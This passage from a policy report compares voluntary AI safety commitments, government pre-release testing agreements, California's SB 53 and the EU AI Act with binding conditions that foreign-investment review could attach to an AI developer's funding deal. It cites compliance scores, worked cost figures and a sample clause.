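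The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would treat as intolerable. If the company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it promised not to develop or release the model. G42, the Abu Dhabi company in the Cerebras and Microsoft deals, was a signatory.

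xAI provides a clear example of a broken promise. It signed in Seoul, but on February 10, 2025 it published only a draft framework, which applied to future models and not to those it already offered. The draft promised an updated version within three months. xAI missed that date, released its new flagship model Grok 4 in July, and published the finished framework in August. Critics noticed the missed deadline because both the promise and the date were public, but nobody had the power to fine xAI or delay the model.

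### How well companies kept the White House promises

The most detailed measurement is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met each one. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

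The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Companies did best on their promise to mark AI-generated content so people can identify it. The eight that make audio or image models averaged 84% on it.

The 16 companies did worst on their promise to secure model weights, where 11 scored zero. The study's abstract gives an average of 17% for this promise, while its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because no company met all three indicators for weight security. Even if the five companies that scored above zero had each met two, the average would have been only 21%.

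These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight promises required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. Some of the companies that scored zero mostly do not develop models, and Meta was publishing the weights of its main models at the time. The result is still worrying for a security clause in the example deal, because a bribed engineer is one of the most likely ways for the fund to get a copy of the weights, and only Anthropic publicly described a programme for detecting disloyal insiders.

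The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is a newer ranking that relies on expert judgement and covers more than the White House commitments. For its Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first and led in five of six areas. This was a modest achievement, since the top grade in the previous edition, in December 2025, was C+. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry as a whole failed on "existential" threats. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, so it is not a neutral judge, although outside experts assign the grades.

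### CAISI's testing agreements

Pre-release testing is the clearest success among the voluntary promises. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This record is better evidence than a company's own account because it comes from the body that received the access.

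Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and the voluntary agreements allow testing in classified settings. The sample testing clause for the example deal would require the same kind of access, so a developer would struggle to argue that this part is unworkable. The clause would also add a deadline and a consequence for not complying. No public information suggests that a developer would face a penalty under the voluntary agreements for withholding a model or releasing one before testing was complete.

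The agreements give outsiders little information. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the first two did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Voluntary access also depends on politics. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, then reversed that request in October 2026. A CFIUS agreement that named the British institute as a substitute tester would be harder to change by informal request, because the companies would have signed it.

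CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An agreement that names CAISI as the tester should therefore cover any successor. It should also specify who may see or influence a test result before the developer gets it, because a White House that wanted good relations with the fund's home government might prefer a passing result.

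### The White House Accord

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The signatories promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend). They also promised to give the responsible staff enough authority, admit outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

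The accord originally contained no dates. In early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the following deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
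| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 promises, since a company will either have hired an auditor by New Year or not. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so it could meet the January deadline with weak standards.

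The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). But Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal AI legislation, and an executive order alone could not easily create new penalties for private companies.

### Executive Order 14409 and informal licensing

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. It binds the agencies but places no duty on developers. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. A later president could revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office.

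Developers may have less choice in practice than the order suggests. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government asked it to, and released it publicly on July 9. OpenAI had good reason to agree, having just seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system de facto licensing.

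CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised the detailed framework for these reviews in August but had not published it by September 10. Conner described it as still unreleased in mid-October. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than two dozen advocacy groups accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers. The same criticism applies to a CFIUS agreement, though its secrecy is easier to justify because it binds only companies that have seen its terms.

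### The 18-day withdrawal

Unlike that review, the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic imposed a legal requirement, and the company withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, traces the letter to Amazon, whose security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards and whose chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company restored public access to Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days.

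The order's legal basis is disputed because a foreigner who uses a model on an American server never receives the software. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency that can choose a proportionate remedy. The sample clause in the example deal shows what such a remedy might look like. If CAISI found the same weakness in an unreleased model, the clause would keep the model from the fund until the developer fixed the problem, without affecting other customers. But the clause would not help if the model was already public or the developer had no foreign investor.

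### SB 53 and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. They must also report on each new model when they deploy it and tell a state agency about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

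The law also requires a large developer to follow its published framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes the voluntary framework of the Seoul commitments a legal duty, although the company still chooses most of what the framework contains.

The EU AI Act reaches further. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and it gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Any company that offers such a model in the EU must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs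 on. The Commission can itself evaluate a model, order its withdrawal from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary and Meta refused, but Meta still has to obey the Act.

### Deal conditions, promises and laws compared

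| | Deal condition | Voluntary commitment | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The parties to one covered transaction | Companies that choose to sign | Developers of very large models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU |
| What is owed | Specific steps against a risk the investor creates | Mostly broad promises about testing, security and audits | A published safety framework that the company must follow, plus incident reports | Documentation for all; testing, security and incident reports for the largest models |
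| Who checks | A monitoring agency, often with a third-party monitor | Usually nobody with legal powers | The attorney general | The European Commission |
| What is published | Usually nothing | The promise, and whatever the company discloses | The framework and a report on each new model | A summary of the training data |
| Sanction | A fine up to the value of the deal, or loss of the investor's access | Bad publicity | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or withdrawal from the market |
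| How long it lasts | Until the agreement or the risk ends | Until the company changes its mind | Until California repeals it or Congress overrides it | Until the EU changes it |

The biggest weakness of deal conditions is that they cover only developers whose deals go through foreign investment review, while SB 53 and the AI Act apply regardless of who owns the company. If the aim is to prevent a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, a rule that depends on the developer's choice of investor makes little sense.

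A deal condition has an advantage in the duties it imposes. The AI Act concerns models on the EU market, so it may not apply when a developer privately gives an unreleased model to a fund in the Gulf. SB 53 might apply, because it counts giving a model to an outsider to use as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The fund's early access could therefore oblige the developer to publish a report on a model it wanted to keep secret. But unlike the sample clause, SB 53 does not require a government test before the handover.

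The sanctions differ greatly in size. In the earlier calculation, the developer gained $50 million by skipping a 30-day test. A $1 million fine under SB 53 would not deter that. If the developer had a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, so even a 10% chance of it would mean an expected loss of $60 million, more than the gain. CFIUS could impose the largest fine in the example deal, but it has disclosed no fine close to its maximum. The Commission has only just gained the power to fine developers, so its maximum is also untested.

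General rules can also last longer than deal conditions. A duty that depends on the fund's access ends when the fund leaves, while a law continues to apply to each new model. Congress could still override SB 53, though Duball reports that its attempts to override state AI laws have so far failed. Voluntary promises can last too. The 2023 commitments outlasted the Biden administration's AI order, though perhaps only because nobody was enforcing them.

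### Whether companies keep binding conditions better than promises

The available evidence cannot prove that companies would do better if the government could fine them, though supporters of deal conditions might cite the 53% average for the White House promises to argue this. Nobody can calculate a comparable score for CFIUS agreements, because their terms and most breaches are secret. A developer that fully complied with a secret agreement would score zero under Wang and colleagues' method, which counts only public evidence.

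The known cases don't settle it either. T-Mobile and GE both failed to meet binding duties, while developers have given CAISI access to dozens of models without a legal duty to do so. But the published CFIUS fines leave out breaches that officials missed or didn't punish, and the number of CAISI tests doesn't show how much access developers withheld.

Cost seems to explain much of why companies keep some promises more widely than others. All 16 companies met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government. If this pattern holds for binding duties, a legal obligation would matter most for securing model weights, which is expensive and wins few customers.

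SB 53 may soon allow a better test, because several developers that published safety frameworks voluntarily now have a legal duty to follow them. Researchers could compare how the same company treated the same promise before and after January 2026. The comparison would be imperfect because the models and the political climate have also changed.

For now, the evidence supports only the claim that a binding duty gives the government a way to respond to a breach, even if it does not make the breach less likely. When xAI missed its deadline, the other signatories and their governments could only complain. If a CFIUS agreement had contained the same deadline, the monitoring agency could have demanded an explanation and a plan to fix the breach, and the committee could have imposed a fine.

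### Whether conditions would push developers towards American money

Another objection is that imposing conditions only on foreign-funded developers would put them at a disadvantage or lead them to choose American investors. Both effects depend on how burdensome the conditions are.

Suppose the testing, security and monitoring duties in the example deal cost the developer $100 million a year for three years, a total of $300 million, or 3% of the fund's $10 billion. An American investor offering the same $10 billion without conditions would then be the better choice if it asked for less than about 5.15% of the company, compared with the fund's 5%. A developer could probably find such an offer when many American investors want to buy shares, but it might accept the conditions if it needs more money than they can supply. The costs are assumptions, but they suggest that moderate conditions could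 change which investor a developer chooses without making foreign money unattractive in general.

A simpler option would be to keep the fund as a passive investor, without the observer seat or early access. That would remove most of the security risk, but also the government's chance to require tests.

The competitive disadvantage is probably small if the conditions stay narrow. The sample clause delays only the fund's access, so the developer could still release its models to the public as soon as a rival with American investors could. A developer that already has a CAISI agreement would have done much of the preparation, and large developers need strong security anyway if they operate in the EU. But a duty to test every model before public release could delay a developer by weeks in a market where rivals release new models every few months.

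The burden would also be uneven, because it would fall mostly on younger developers that depend on outside investors.

Government contracts can impose similar duties without this problem. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring developers to pass a government safety review to be eligible for federal contracts (Godoy, 2026, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*). The review would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Like a deal condition, this would use something the company wants as leverage. But it would treat American-funded and foreign-funded developers alike, and the government would regain that leverage whenever a contract came up for renewal. However, a developer with little government business could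 ignore the requirement.

### Turning a company's own policy into a binding duty

A hybrid approach would use the mitigation agreement to make part of the developer's published safety framework binding. The agency would not have to write a standard from scratch, and the developer would struggle to argue that its own policy was unreasonable. Because the framework is public, employees and researchers could also notice when the developer departed from it.

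The agency could not adopt the whole framework as it stands. Most frameworks deal mainly with model risk, such as loss of human control, but the condition must address a risk the deal creates. The executive order on CFIUS also generally bars conditions that only make a company promise to obey existing law, and SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their frameworks. The condition would therefore need to add something, such as government monitoring, a fixed version of the framework or a link to the fund's access.

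The main danger is that companies would write weaker safety policies. A developer that expects CFIUS to enforce every sentence of its safety policy has a reason to replace "two people must approve each transfer of weights" with "we use appropriate controls". It could do this just before filing the deal. Rivals that might want foreign money later could do the same, which could weaken safety commitments across the industry.

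Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The report came six months after SB 53 made safety frameworks enforceable in California. The timing fits the worry that enforceability leads companies to weaken their policies, but competition or the cost of compliance could explain the changes equally well.

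An agency could reduce the danger by choosing an earlier version of the policy and controlling later changes:

> The developer will follow the weight security section of its safety framework, as published 12 months before the parties filed this transaction, for every version the fund may use. A later version of that section applies only if the monitoring agency agrees in writing that it gives at least as much protection.

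The 12-month rule would stop a developer from weakening its policy shortly before a deal, but not from doing so earlier. It also would not help if the original policy was vague. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies' commitments state a precise goal and what evidence would show that the company had met it. Few policies do this throughout, so the agency should make only the precise parts binding and keep its own short list of fixed controls as a minimum. The developer would then gain little by weakening its policy, because the fixed controls would apply anyway.
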